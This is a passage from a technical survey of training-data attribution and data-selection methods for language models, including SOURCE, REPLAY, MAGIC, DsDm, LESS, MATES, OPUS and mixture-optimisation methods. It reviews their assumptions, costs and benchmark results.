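Each H is the Hessian at one step, and each bracket shrinks the shift in directions where the loss curves steeply. TracIn leaves out the brackets. Computing them exactly requires storing the parameters from every step, and by 2024, the largest model for which anyone had done this had 300,000 parameters.

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a shortcut called SOURCE. It divides the run into a few segments and assumes that the average gradient and Hessian stay constant within each one. The long product of brackets for a segment of K steps then simplifies, so that a shift made before the segment, in a direction with curvature σ, is multiplied by exp(−ηKσ), where η is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01 and 1,000 steps, a shift along a direction with curvature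 1 almost disappears, while one along a direction with curvature 0.01 keeps about 90% of its size.

SOURCE can therefore estimate how much of a pretraining document's effect remains after fine-tuning, by treating the two stages as separate segments. Influence functions can't do this, because they assume that the final parameters are at a minimum for all of the data together. With only one segment, SOURCE is close to the influence function with damping 1/(ηK). People otherwise choose the damping by hand, and this formula implies that it should be stronger the less a model has trained.

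Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints, so SOURCE took about six times as much compute as an influence function with EK-FAC. In their tests on models with up to 120 million parameters, SOURCE predicted the results of retraining better than existing methods, especially for models that had not finished training or had trained in several stages. SOURCE averages over the possible orders of documents within a segment, so it can't distinguish a document's first appearance from its last.

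### Why step-by-step estimates go wrong

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, looked for the sources of error in this family of methods. They took an example's true effect to be the change in loss after leaving it out of one training step and repeating the rest of the run.

The most important correctable error was assuming the wrong optimiser, the rule that converts gradients into parameter changes. Most step-by-step methods assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually train with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to scale each parameter's step separately. Removing an example therefore changes later steps through these averages as well as through the parameters. When Deng and colleagues accounted for this, the rank correlation with the true answer improved in every setting they tried.

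| Model and learning rate | Assuming plain gradient descent | Following AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier (CNN), 0.0001 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| GPT-2, 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

The two Llama rows show that some error remains even with the correct optimiser. This error comes mainly from treating each step as a straight line, and it grows with the learning rate and the number of steps left in training. Estimates for examples used near the end of training were almost perfect, even at high learning rates.

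This affects how far ahead a developer should look when choosing data during training. Deng and colleagues scored candidate examples by their estimated effect a set number of steps later. On handwritten digits, the best number of steps was 5 at the highest learning rate and 25 at the lowest. Looking further ahead captures more of an example's real effect but also adds error, which eventually outweighs the added information. In four settings, choosing data this way did at least as well as scoring all the data over a complete run and then retraining.

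### REPLAY: exact metagradients

One can also compute the derivative through training without these approximations. A metagradient is the derivative of a trained model's performance with respect to a choice made before training, such as the weight of each example. Computing it requires going through the training run backwards, with the full state of the model and optimiser at each step. Storing every state takes too much space. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) introduces REPLAY, an algorithm that stores a few states and recreates the others as needed.

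REPLAY splits the run into k segments and saves only the state at the start of each. To go backwards through the last segment, it trains through that segment again, this time saving k states within it. It keeps subdividing until it has k consecutive states in memory, computes the derivative through them, deletes them and moves to the stretch before. A run of T steps requires storing on the order of k logₖ T states and doing the equivalent of 1 + logₖ T training runs. With 10,000 steps and k = 10, that is about 40 states instead of 10,000, and the equivalent of five training runs. The repeated runs have to match the original exactly, so the order of the data and all other random choices must be fixed.

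An exact derivative can still be useless. When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training procedures, the metagradients were often infinite. A tiny change to the data can alter the final model unpredictably in these procedures, so the derivative at one point is a poor guide to what happens a short distance away. They call a procedure "metasmooth" if it responds steadily to small changes. To measure this, they train three times: on the original data, on slightly altered data, and on data altered twice as much in the same direction. In a metasmooth procedure, doubling the alteration moves most parameters further in the direction the first alteration moved them.

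Making an image classifier metasmooth involved changes such as widening the network, scaling down its outputs and moving its normalisation layers, which slightly reduced its accuracy. Finding suitable changes for a new model can take a lot of work. A simpler option is to train normally for a few hundred steps and start the calculation there, but the data used in those first steps get no scores.

### Better models and worse ones from the same algorithm

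A developer can use metagradients to improve a dataset step by step. Metagradient descent starts with a random selection and trains a model on it. It then computes whether slightly increasing each candidate's weight would raise or lower the target loss. For a random fraction of the candidates, it adds a copy of those that would lower the loss and removes a copy of those that would raise it, then trains again. It recomputes the metagradients after every change, so it never relies on those from one dataset to judge a completely different one.

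Engstrom and colleagues tried this on DataComp-small, a competition to choose training data for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Their improvement over unfiltered data was twice the previous leader's. They guided the selection with spare examples from the competition's test tasks, so the result shows what is possible when the developer knows the target well.

They also chose fine-tuning data for Gemma-2B, a language model from Google. Compared with training on all the data, their selection raised the model's score on a set of reasoning tasks from 35.2% to 36.7% and on a general knowledge exam from 41.2% to 42.5%. LESS, an earlier selection method based on gradients, reached 35.2% and 41.8%. The results showed signs of overfitting, which is unsurprising because the algorithm adjusts 270,679 counts to fit a handful of examples.

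In the same paper, Engstrom and colleagues use the same derivative, the metagradient, to make a model worse instead of better. By corrupting a small fraction of the training images, they lowered a classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 78%, whereas the best previous attack had lowered it only to 91%. The attacker must know the training set and the training procedure, which the developer always does and an outsider often doesn't.

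### MAGIC: predicting one particular model

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) uses REPLAY to compute an exact influence function. Datamodels and TRAK predict the average result of retraining, because training twice on the same data gives two somewhat different models, and no attribution method can explain that difference by the data. MAGIC instead fixes the starting parameters, the order of the data and every other source of randomness, then predicts how a particular model would have turned out with different data. This is closer to what an auditor wants to know about an assistant that has already harmed someone.

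With a random 1% of the training data removed, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 for a CIFAR-10 classifier, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. Its LDS was 0.97 for Gemma-2B fine-tuned on instructions, where TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes accurately, while TRAK and EK-FAC were wrong by orders of magnitude.

The main drawback is that each target needs its own pass through training, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For a single target, this was still 20 to 100 times faster than TRAK or EK-FAC on CIFAR-10, but those methods need little extra compute as targets are added. A developer who wants to lower the average loss on an exam has only one target, however many questions the exam contains, while an auditor who wants to trace 500 separate answers has 500 targets.

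In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the compute needed by calculating metagradients for mixtures of targets and working out the individual scores from them. For 500 CIFAR-10 photographs, the best version had an LDS of 0.34 with 50 passes and 0.45 with 100, compared with 0.91 for the full 500 passes. For now, tracing many answers accurately takes almost as much compute as tracing them one at a time.

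MAGIC also becomes less accurate as the change to the data grows. On CIFAR-10, its LDS was 0.91 when Chen and colleagues removed 1% of the images and 0.78 when they removed 5%. For a small language model fine-tuned on 2,048 passages, it stayed above 0.99 in both cases, so the decline depends heavily on the task. Ilyas and Engstrom attribute the decline to the straight-line assumption, which MAGIC shares with every other influence function. Its derivative is exact, but only for small changes to the full training set, and after such changes each copy of the forum answer still makes the other redundant. MAGIC would therefore give both copies scores near zero and wrongly predict that the assistant will keep repeating the false claim after the developer deletes both.

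## How are scores turned into a training set?

Developers who choose data by attribution mostly follow the same six steps:

1. collect a target set, a small sample of the tasks the model should do well;
2. score every document in a candidate pool by its estimated effect on the loss on the target set;
3. decide how much data to keep, and take the documents with the best scores;
4. make sure that the selection isn't full of near copies;
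5. train a model on it; and
6. test the model on tasks outside the target set.

The ideal selection is the subset of a given size that produces the lowest target loss after training. The only sure way to find it is to train on every possible subset, which is impossible because there are too many. But if each document has a fixed score and a subset's score is the sum of its documents' scores, the best subset of k documents is the k documents with the best scores. Selection then only requires sorting the documents by score, but this ignores how documents interact.

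### What can go wrong at each step

The target set is usually small, but it has to represent everything the developer wants from the model. Suppose the developer of the health assistant uses 200 questions that physicians have answered well. If all 200 concern adults, documents about children's doses get low scores, and the selection may leave them out. Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024) saw a loss of this kind in *DSDM*, where a model trained on data chosen for a passage-completion task had less world knowledge than one trained on random data.

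Testing on the same questions used to choose the data would hide the problem. He et al. split their sample of each task in two, using one part to choose data and the other to test. Both parts still come from the same task, so only testing on a different task can show what the model has lost.

In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tried training directly on the target examples instead of using them to select data, and performance dropped sharply. One of their target sets contained only nine examples.

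The scores can also favour documents for irrelevant reasons, such as length. In fine-tuning, the gradient of an answer is the average over its tokens, and long answers tend to have smaller gradients than short ones. Ranking by the plain dot product therefore fills the selection with short answers, which made Xia and colleagues' models markedly worse. Another problem is that the scores predict the loss, while users care whether the answer is right. Xia and colleagues found that a lower loss did not always bring higher accuracy, which they attribute partly to tasks that require long answers.

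Keeping fewer documents raises their average score, but with a fixed number of training tokens, the model trains on each one more times. Despite this repetition, the smallest selections produced the best models in Engstrom and colleagues' tests.

Sorting also lets in duplicates, because copies of a high-scoring page score highly too. A common alternative is to draw documents at random, with probability proportional to exp(score/τ), where τ is called the temperature. At a temperature of 1, a document that scores one unit higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn next. At 0.1, it is about 22,000 times as likely, which is close to sorting. Random draws allow more kinds of document into the selection and limit the damage from errors in the scores, but they don't filter out duplicates, since each copy of a page has the same chance of being drawn.

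### DsDm: one list from small models

DsDm (dataset selection with datamodels), from 2024, was an early demonstration of the whole procedure on pretraining data. The candidate pool was C4, a cleaned crawl of the English-language web, split into about 217 million pieces of 1,024 tokens. Engstrom and colleagues used TRAK on four models with 125 million parameters to estimate each piece's weight in a datamodel of the target loss. They averaged the weights over the target examples and kept the pieces whose average weights predicted the lowest target loss.

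In the first experiments, models with 125 million parameters were trained on 6 billion tokens chosen for a single task. On unseen examples of that task, they matched a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on randomly chosen data with ten times the compute.

For a harder test, of general ability, Engstrom and colleagues chose data for three tasks together: SQuAD (reading comprehension), Jeopardy (general knowledge) and LAMBADA (passage completion). They used the data selected with small models to train models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, then tested these on 15 other benchmarks. The largest did as well on average as a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on randomly selected data with twice the compute. Three standard filtering methods did no better than random selection.

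The average hides a large difference between kinds of task. These are the mean accuracies in each category, with three benchmarks per category:

| Category | Random data | DsDm | Random data, twice the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 27.1 | 33.0 | 29.3 |
| World knowledge | 29.7 | 34.3 | 35.4 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 54.8 | 54.4 | 56.4 |
| Language understanding | 61.2 | 60.5 | 63.1 |
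| Symbolic problems | 9.0 | 9.4 | 7.2 |
| All 15 benchmarks | 36.3 | 38.3 | 38.3 |

DsDm's whole gain comes from the two categories that resemble SQuAD and Jeopardy. Extra compute also improved commonsense reasoning and language understanding, but DsDm improved neither, even though LAMBADA was meant to cover language understanding. It is therefore fair to say that DsDm is equivalent to twice the compute on average, but this is misleading about what the model learned.

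The chosen text often looked useless. For SQuAD, high-scoring pieces included a garbled advertisement for leather sofas and a repetitive dictionary entry for "adventurer". Some of the lowest-scoring pieces contained questions and answers, yet training on the lowest-scoring data gave worse results than training on random data. A person, or a classifier trained on clean prose, would probably have preferred the question-and-answer text to the advertisement.

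*MATES* (Yu, Das and Xiong, 2024), a later paper by a different team, found that DsDm beat random selection on nine benchmarks by only 0.4 points for a model with 410 million parameters and 0.3 points for one with 1 billion. In 2025, the metagradient methods replaced DsDm's approximate datamodel with an exact derivative.

### LESS: fine-tuning data from a few examples

LESS selects examples for instruction tuning, the stage of fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests. Xia and colleagues had a pool of about 270,000 examples and wanted the 5% that would most improve a particular skill. Their algorithm has five steps:

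1. Fine-tune the model on a random 5% of the pool for four passes, and save a checkpoint after each.
2. At each checkpoint, compute the change that each example would make to the parameters, and compress it to 8,192 numbers.
3. Compute the gradients of the target examples and compress them in the same way.
4. Score each example by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, multiplied by the learning rate and summed over the checkpoints.
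5. Keep the top 5% and fine-tune on them.

The score modifies TracIn in two ways. The second step uses the update the Adam optimiser would make instead of the raw gradient, and cosine similarity removes the advantage of short answers. If the target covers several subjects, an example's score is its highest score on any one of them, so an example that helps only with law can still be selected.

The first step is a short training run on random data, which supplies plausible checkpoints for TracIn. TracIn needs checkpoints from the final training run, but the developer hasn't yet chosen the data for that run. Omitting the short run removed almost all of the benefit of LESS. With Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, the average score on three benchmarks was 46.0 with random data, 46.2 with LESS but no short run, and 49.3 with the full method. ZOIF, a method from He and colleagues, omits this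 kind of run to save compute. They acknowledge that its scores then match the classical influence function only if the average gradient is near zero.

Xia and colleagues summarise the gain over random selection as 2 to 5 points, though individual gains for their three models range from 0.6 to 4.8. When the same model was used for selection and training, the selected 5% gave better results than the full pool in five of nine comparisons. This happened in all three comparisons for Mistral-7B but only one for Llama-2-7B. Irrelevant examples apparently do some harm, but a small selection can also leave out useful ones.

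LESS often selected examples that looked little like the target. For a target question in Bengali about a passage, two simpler methods selected Bengali examples of other tasks, such as detecting hate speech. LESS selected an English example of answering a question from a passage, which requires the same skill as the target.

Computing the update vectors took 48 hours on one A100 processor, and storing them required 17.7 gigabytes. After that, selecting data for a new target took less than a minute. Data chosen with Llama-2-7B also improved a larger Llama model and Mistral-7B. The method is far too slow for pretraining. When Yu and colleagues tried it on their 410-million-parameter model, it required 39 times as much compute as ordinary training and raised the average score by 0.1.

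### Why the best data changes during training

DsDm and LESS each produce one list for the whole run. *Data Selection via Optimal Control for Language Models* (2024) derives conditions that the best such list must satisfy. It treats training as a system that evolves over time, with the document weights as the controls, and applies a standard theorem, Pontryagin's maximum principle. Each step has a "target vector", a direction for the parameters that takes the rest of the run into account, and a document is valuable if its gradient aligns with these vectors over the run. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so weights that satisfy them may still not be the best.

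The theorem normally lets the controls vary over time, but the paper keeps each document's weight constant because it chooses the data before training begins. Constant weights can work less well than varying ones, because a document's gradient shrinks as the model learns the document, and the target gradient shifts towards whatever the model still gets wrong.

Early in pretraining, the future health assistant can barely write a sentence, so almost any clear English lowers its loss on the physicians' questions. Later it needs medical vocabulary, and later still, facts about specific drugs. By the end, an elementary biology textbook that formed much of its medical ability may score near zero. A developer who scores documents with the finished model and trains a new model from scratch on the highest-scoring ones could therefore leave out a textbook that the new model needs.

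Xing, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection*, measured how quickly such scores go out of date. They trained a model with about 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of computer code. At five points in the run, they scored the same 20,000 files by training on each file for a single step and measuring the change in loss on seven programming tasks. The rank correlation between the scores at 20 billion and 40 billion tokens was 0.56, and between 20 billion and 100 billion it was 0.26. The ranking was more stable late in the run, with a correlation of 0.69 between 80 billion and 100 billion tokens.

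Extreme scores were more consistent, especially those of harmful files, so a fixed list of files to exclude should stay useful longer than a fixed list of files to include.

The scores also depended heavily on the task. File rankings for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, agreed fairly well across its Python, Java and C++ versions, with correlations above 0.5. But rankings for DS-1000, a set of data-science problems, had correlations between −0.11 and −0.38 with those for HumanEval. Files that helped with one tended to hurt the other, even though DS-1000 and one version of HumanEval both use Python.

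Files in a task's own language also didn't help more on average. For the C++ version of HumanEval, C++ files had the lowest average score of the ten languages in the pool. Their scores also varied the most, with some files unusually helpful and others unusually harmful. Adding more C++ files indiscriminately would have been a poor strategy, but choosing among them could have made a large difference. Ratings of each file's educational value by OpenAI's GPT-4o did not separate the helpful files from the harmful ones.

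When Xing and colleagues continued training the model on the better-scoring half of the files, it did better on most of the seven tasks than when they used the worse half. This confirms that the ranking is informative, but beating the worse half is easier than beating random data. The target set for HumanEval also included the test problems themselves, with solutions written by another model, which gave the method a further advantage.

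### MATES: predicting scores with a small model

If the best data keeps changing, a developer has to score the pool repeatedly, and computing gradients for hundreds of billions of tokens each time would take too long. Yu and colleagues' method, MATES, measures the influence of a small sample and trains another model to predict the rest:

1. Train the language model on random data for 10,000 steps.
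2. Take a sample of documents. For each one, train for a single step, record how much the loss on a reference task changes, and undo the step.
3. Train BERT-base, a small text model, to predict this change from the document's text.
4. Use BERT-base to score the whole pool, and draw 20% of it at random, with better-scoring documents more likely to be drawn.
5. Train on that selection for 10,000 steps, then go back to the second step.

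This procedure needs no Hessian because it measures the effect of a training step directly. However, it measures only the immediate effect, so a document gets no credit for preparing the model to learn something much later.

Yu and colleagues trained on 25 billion tokens from C4. Replacing random selection with MATES raised average accuracy on nine benchmarks from 44.5 to 45.8 for a model with 410 million parameters and from 46.4 to 47.5 for one with 1 billion. Each average has an error of about half a point because the number of test questions is limited. The advantage over random selection is therefore probably real, but most of the differences between MATES and the other methods are too small to rank them. Selection added 28% to the compute for the smaller model and 13% for the larger one.

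MATES scores documents one at a time and adds up the results, so it can choose several documents that teach the same thing. Its successor, *Group-Level Data Selection for Efficient Pretraining* (2025), also trains the small model to predict relationships between documents, so a second copy of a page already in the selection should receive a lower score. In a test on the last 100 steps of a pretraining run, when the learning rate falls towards zero, this improved performance by 6% over scoring documents individually. Measuring the group effects directly instead of predicting them nearly doubled the gain, so the small model captures only part of the interactions between documents.

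Xing and colleagues' results cast more doubt on the prediction step. They applied the same approach to code, using a similar small model, RoBERTa-base, and selecting new data every 20 billion tokens. The resulting language model was no better than one trained on randomly selected data. The rank correlation between predicted and measured scores never exceeded 0.17. Increasing the number of measured files from 20,000 to 80,000 barely changed the correlation, so a shortage of examples was not the main problem.

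They suggest that a small model can't understand code well enough, and that one score can't serve tasks with conflicting needs. A third possibility is that a file's text reveals little about its influence, which also depends on what the language model already knows. RoBERTa-base can only infer this from the sample. The same limit applies to web pages, though their general style and subject may be better clues to their influence.

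### OPUS: choosing data at every step

Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *OPUS*, avoid both the fixed list and the predictor. At each training step, their method reads a small group of candidate documents, typically 32, scores them with the current model, trains on half and discards the rest. The score of a candidate z is

U(z) = η u(z) · g − η² u(z) · G

Here η is the learning rate, g is the gradient of the target loss, and u(z) is the candidate's gradient after the optimiser rescales it. G is the sum of u over the candidates already chosen for this step. The first term increases with how much the candidate would reduce the target loss. The second term penalises the candidate for repeating the effect of those already chosen.

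Suppose two copies of a page each score 0.20 and an unrelated page scores 0.19. Once one copy is in the batch, the redundancy penalty might lower the other's score to 0.16, putting it behind the unrelated page. A copy that arrives thousands of steps later needs no penalty, because the model has already learned the page. The size of the penalty is somewhat arbitrary, because Wang and colleagues save compute by replacing the Hessian of the target loss in the exact derivation with the identity matrix.

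The target set also differs from those of earlier methods. Gradients on benchmark questions are noisy and unlike those on web text, so Wang and colleagues search the pretraining data for documents that resemble the questions. They use 30 million tokens of them as the target set.

Computing every gradient in full would make training more than 3.5 times slower. OPUS uses only the first 512 tokens of each candidate and, like LoGra, compresses each gradient without first building it in full. This reduces the extra compute to 4.7%.

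Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens of web text, using either AdamW or a newer optimiser, Muon. They claim an average improvement of 2.2 points over random selection, but the gains on ten benchmarks range from 0.5 to 2.1 points across the four combinations of model and optimiser.

For the larger model with Muon, most of the gain comes from a single benchmark. WSC asks what a pronoun refers to and offers two choices, so guessing would give 50%. The score rose from 36.5% with random data to 48.1% with OPUS, which is still below guessing and therefore weak evidence of a better model. Leaving out WSC also changes the conclusions of two further experiments, in which Wang and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time:

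| Selection method | Average of ten benchmarks | Average without WSC |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.3 | 40.7 |
| OPUS, always taking the top scores | 40.5 | 40.9 |
| OPUS, target set not matched to the benchmarks | 41.0 | 41.4 |
| Full OPUS | 41.8 | 41.0 |

With all ten benchmarks included, sampling candidates at random in proportion to exp(U/τ) looks much better than always taking the top scores, and matching the target set to the benchmarks looks helpful. Without WSC, random sampling has almost no advantage, and matching the target set looks harmful. The general argument about copies and noisy scores therefore supports using random sampling to protect diversity more strongly than this experiment does.

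The evidence is better for the smaller model with AdamW, which improved on nine of the ten benchmarks and raised its average from 39.3 to 41.4. Wang and colleagues also tested the larger model on six benchmarks that were not used to build the target set. The average rose from 38.1 with random data to 40.1 with OPUS, the highest of the nine methods they compared, but half of that gain again came from one two-choice test.

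OPUS was also tested in continued pretraining of Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on a scientific encyclopedia. Training on half a billion tokens selected by OPUS gave better results on two science benchmarks than training on 3 billion unselected tokens. OPUS scored about twice as many tokens as the model trained on, which was still only a third of the text. Scores from the current model suit this task well because they can pick out the parts of the encyclopedia that the model doesn't yet know.

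## When is it better to set source proportions than to score documents?

A developer can decide what share of the training tokens comes from each source instead of judging every document. A source, or domain, is any group of documents that the developer treats as a unit, such as an encyclopedia, a programming language or all web pages about health. Mixture optimisation is the search for the shares that give the lowest target loss. With m sources, the developer chooses m non-negative shares that add up to one. If training uses R tokens, a source with share p supplies pR of them, drawn at random.

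Setting source proportions is a much smaller problem than choosing documents. The largest mixture that Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) optimise in *Olmix* has 64 sources, whereas the Olmo team still had 9.7 billion web documents after removing copies. A person can read through 64 proportions and correct any that look wrong. The developer can also test a mixture by training a small model on it, without any influence estimates. If the developer does use document scores, averaging them across a source reduces noise, since the average over 10,000 documents contains only a hundredth as much random error as a single score.

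### What an average hides

Suppose the developer of the health assistant has a forum with 6,000 answers. Half come from people who know the subject, and training on one of these lowers the target loss by 3 units. The other half recommend folk remedies, and each raises the loss by 3 units. If the effects add up, the forum's average effect is zero, so changing its share of the training data makes no difference to the loss. Scoring the documents would let the developer keep only the 3,000 good answers. If each bad answer instead raised the loss by 4 units, the forum would raise the loss on average, and mixture optimisation would drop all of it, including the half that helps.

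A source's average effect can hide wide variation among its documents. In Xing and colleagues' experiments on code, C++ files had the lowest average effect on C++ problems but also the widest spread. Matlin and colleagues warn that broad groups can conceal opposing effects, but they add that the sum of document scores doesn't equal the effect of the group.

A developer can reduce the problem by splitting the source. If the forum marks answers from verified clinicians, those answers can become a source of their own. But Chen and colleagues found that the number of trial runs has to grow in proportion to the number of sources, m, and they recommend at least 3(m + 1) runs. That means 195 runs for 64 sources and about 18,000 if every forum answer is its own source. In the second case, mixture optimisation becomes a datamodel, with one weight per document.

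### DoReMi and RegMix: learning proportions from small models

DoReMi (Xie et al., 2023) became the standard comparison for later methods. It uses two small models to set the source proportions for a large one. The first, the reference model, trains on a starting mixture. While the second trains, the algorithm subtracts the reference model's loss on each source from the second model's loss on the same text. Sources where this difference, the excess loss, is large get more weight in later steps. The large model then trains on the average of the weights over the whole run.

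Subtracting the reference loss matters because some text stays hard to predict however long a model trains. Suppose the second model's loss is 5.0 on scrambled product listings and 3.0 on an encyclopedia, while the reference model's losses are 4.9 and 2.5. The listings have the higher loss, but the encyclopedia has the larger excess loss, 0.5 compared with 0.1, so its weight rises more. DoReMi is designed to improve performance on every source and has no separate target, so the developer of a health assistant cannot directly specify that medicine matters most.

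Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, replaced the two long runs with many short ones:

1. Draw 512 random mixtures of 17 sources, and train a model with 1 million parameters on 1 billion tokens of each.
2. Measure each model's loss on the target, in this case a validation set of web text.
3. Fit a regression that predicts the loss from the 17 proportions.
4. Use it to predict the loss for a huge number of untried mixtures, and average the 100 best. (A million predictions take under ten seconds.)
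5. Train the large model on that average.

Together, the 512 runs used about 2% of the compute needed to train one model with 1 billion parameters. To check the predictions, Liu and colleagues trained 64 models of that larger size, each on 25 billion tokens with a different mixture. The rank correlation between predicted and actual loss was 0.97 when the regression used decision trees and 0.88 when it used a weighted sum of the proportions. The difference suggests that sources interact, so the value of more code, for example, depends on what else is in the mixture. General web text was more strongly associated with good benchmark scores than Wikipedia was, although developers had often favoured Wikipedia for its apparent quality.

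### FastMix: proportions by gradient descent

Tan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FastMix*, need only one small model. They use the fact that drawing a source twice as often has the same average effect on training as counting its loss twice as much. The proportions αᵢ can therefore act as weights in the training loss:

training loss = α₁L₁(θ) + α₂L₂(θ) + … + αₘLₘ(θ)

Here Lᵢ is the average loss on source i. Gradient descent can adjust these weights just as it adjusts the model's parameters, and the algorithm alternates between the two. After one ordinary training step with learning rate η, the target loss f changes with αᵢ at the rate

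−η ∇f · ∇Lᵢ

This applies TracIn's dot product of gradients to a whole source instead of a single document. A source gains weight if training on it moves the parameters in a direction that also lowers the target loss.

In a test on RegMix's 17 sources, FastMix's search took 1.3 processor-hours, compared with 720.5 for RegMix. Models with 1 billion parameters averaged 48.2 on 14 benchmarks when trained on FastMix's mixture and 47.2 when trained on RegMix's. The saving in compute is more important than the modest one-point lead. FastMix had a bigger lead when choosing fine-tuning data for a model with 7 billion parameters, scoring 65.4 against 59.9 for the next best method. But the small models in that test had about 1.5 billion parameters, and Tan and colleagues had enough compute to train only 64 of them for RegMix instead of the usual 512.

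Like MATES, FastMix looks only one step ahead, so it is greedy and sensitive to noise, as the paper acknowledges. FastMix also reports that on industrial data, a mathematical penalty often failed to stop the weights from collapsing onto a few sources. A firm limit on each source, such as three times its original share, worked better.

### TiKMiX: influence for a whole source

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *TiKMiX*, bring influence functions to mixtures. Their "group influence" of a source S on a target f is

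−∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ Σ ∇L(z, θ), summed over the documents z in S

This formula is the sum of the influences of single documents, because the Hessian and the target gradient are the same for every document. They argue that such a sum misses interactions within the group, but their formula misses them too. Group influence therefore handles two copies of the forum answer as badly as ordinary influence functions do. Its advantage is that it needs less storage and computation, since it doesn't require storing a gradient for each document and can estimate a source's average from a sample. In their tests, measuring influence on 0.1 billion tokens worked about as well as using 0.5 billion, with average benchmark scores of 45.5 and 45.6.

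The simpler version, TiKMiX-D, estimates the influence of each source on each task, then searches for proportions that give a large total benefit, spread it evenly over the tasks and keep the mixture diverse. It excludes any mixture estimated to make a task do worse than under the previous mixture. It repeats the search during training, as the most useful mixture changes. TiKMiX-M starts from the proportions TiKMiX-D finds, computes the influence of many nearby mixtures and fits a regression to try to capture interactions between sources. But at a fixed checkpoint, a mixture's group influence is the weighted average of its sources' influences, so it is hard to see what interactions the regression could find.

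Wang, Liu and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens of web text, divided into 26 sources:

| Method | Compute for the search (10¹⁸ operations) | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Proportions set by people | 0 | 43.4 |
| DoReMi | 42 | 43.7 |
| RegMix | 3.7 | 43.9 |
| TiKMiX-D | 0.7 | 45.5 |
| TiKMiX-M | 3.2 | 45.9 |

More than half of TiKMiX-M's lead over RegMix comes from two sets of school science questions, but TiKMiX-M also gained about 1.5 points on the four benchmarks that the team classed as out-of-domain. The evidence that group influence predicts benchmark scores is weaker, because the correlation of 0.79 comes from only ten mixtures and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.95.

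### Do small models rank data as large ones do?

DoReMi, RegMix and FastMix all assume that the best mixture for a small proxy model is also good for a large one. DsDm makes the same assumption about the documents it selects. The two models should rank the mixtures or documents in the same order, but their losses don't have to match.

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained models of several sizes on each of ten training sets and compared their losses on six test sets. Six of the training sets came from data sources, such as Wikipedia or books, and the other four from selection methods such as DsDm. A proxy with 57 million parameters used 175 times less compute than the largest model, which had 760 million. The proxy's losses accounted for at least 97% of the variation in the large model's losses on four of the test sets, 89% on the Pile, a broad text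 collection, and only 65% on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. With 370 times less compute, the proxies also became unreliable on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions.

A proxy can be useful even when it can't do the task. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, the small models did no better than guessing, but their losses still tracked those of the large model. Choosing individual documents seems to require a stronger proxy. When Khaddaj and colleagues used DsDm to select data for the large model, the benefit began to shrink once the proxy's training compute was a quarter of the large model's, though the selected data still beat random data.

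Their ten training sets differed greatly, and it is easier to rank Wikipedia against scientific papers than to rank two versions of the same web crawl. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) made the harder comparison. They used 25 collections, many of which differed only in filtering, deduplication or proportions. On each, they trained models of 14 sizes with three random seeds, for 1,050 models in all. They then tested whether small models' results predicted which collection in each of the 300 possible pairs would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model. Predictions from 150-million-parameter models were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

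Extrapolating from several small model sizes with a scaling law, a formula for how performance improves with compute, was no more accurate than comparing models at one small size with the same compute. The choice of performance measure mattered more. Small models get almost every programming problem wrong, so their accuracy is a poor guide to which data is better. When Magnusson and colleagues instead used the probability that the model gave to the correct solution, the share of correct decisions on programming tests rose from about chance to 80%. The same change did not help with two mathematics tests.

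In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) object that such comparisons train every model with the same settings, whereas developers tune a large run's settings to suit its data. In one of their tests, slightly raising the learning rate reversed the ranking of a web collection and a version of it with stricter removal of repetitive text.

Their explanation starts from a single training step, which changes the target loss by approximately

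−η ∇f · ∇L + ½η² ∇Lᵀ H_f ∇L

where H_f is the Hessian of the target loss. The first term measures how well the data's gradient lines up with the target's. The second is a penalty for overshooting where the target loss curves upwards, and it grows with the square of the learning rate. Take two invented datasets:

| Dataset | ∇f · ∇L | ∇Lᵀ H_f ∇L | Change in target loss at η = 0.001 | Change at η = 0.02 |
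|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 40 | −0.00098 | −0.012 |
| B | 0.8 | 10 | −0.00080 | −0.014 |

Dataset A is better at the low learning rate and B at the high one. A proxy trained at the higher rate would make B look better, even if A would produce the better large model once the large model's settings were tuned for each dataset.

Proxies rank datasets more accurately when they are trained with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, around 0.00001 to 0.000001. Wang, Wu and colleagues tested this on 23 datasets that differed in their sources, filtering and treatment of duplicates, and tuned the large models separately for each dataset. At the usual learning rates, the rank correlation between proxies and large models was below 0.75. At the lower rates, it was above 0.92 for all three families of proxy, even though the proxies themselves were worse models. The team proved that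 the method works for a simplified kind of network, but the evidence for language models comes only from the experiments, which covered only training without repeated data. This leaves a gap for mixtures, because raising the share of a small source means repeating it.

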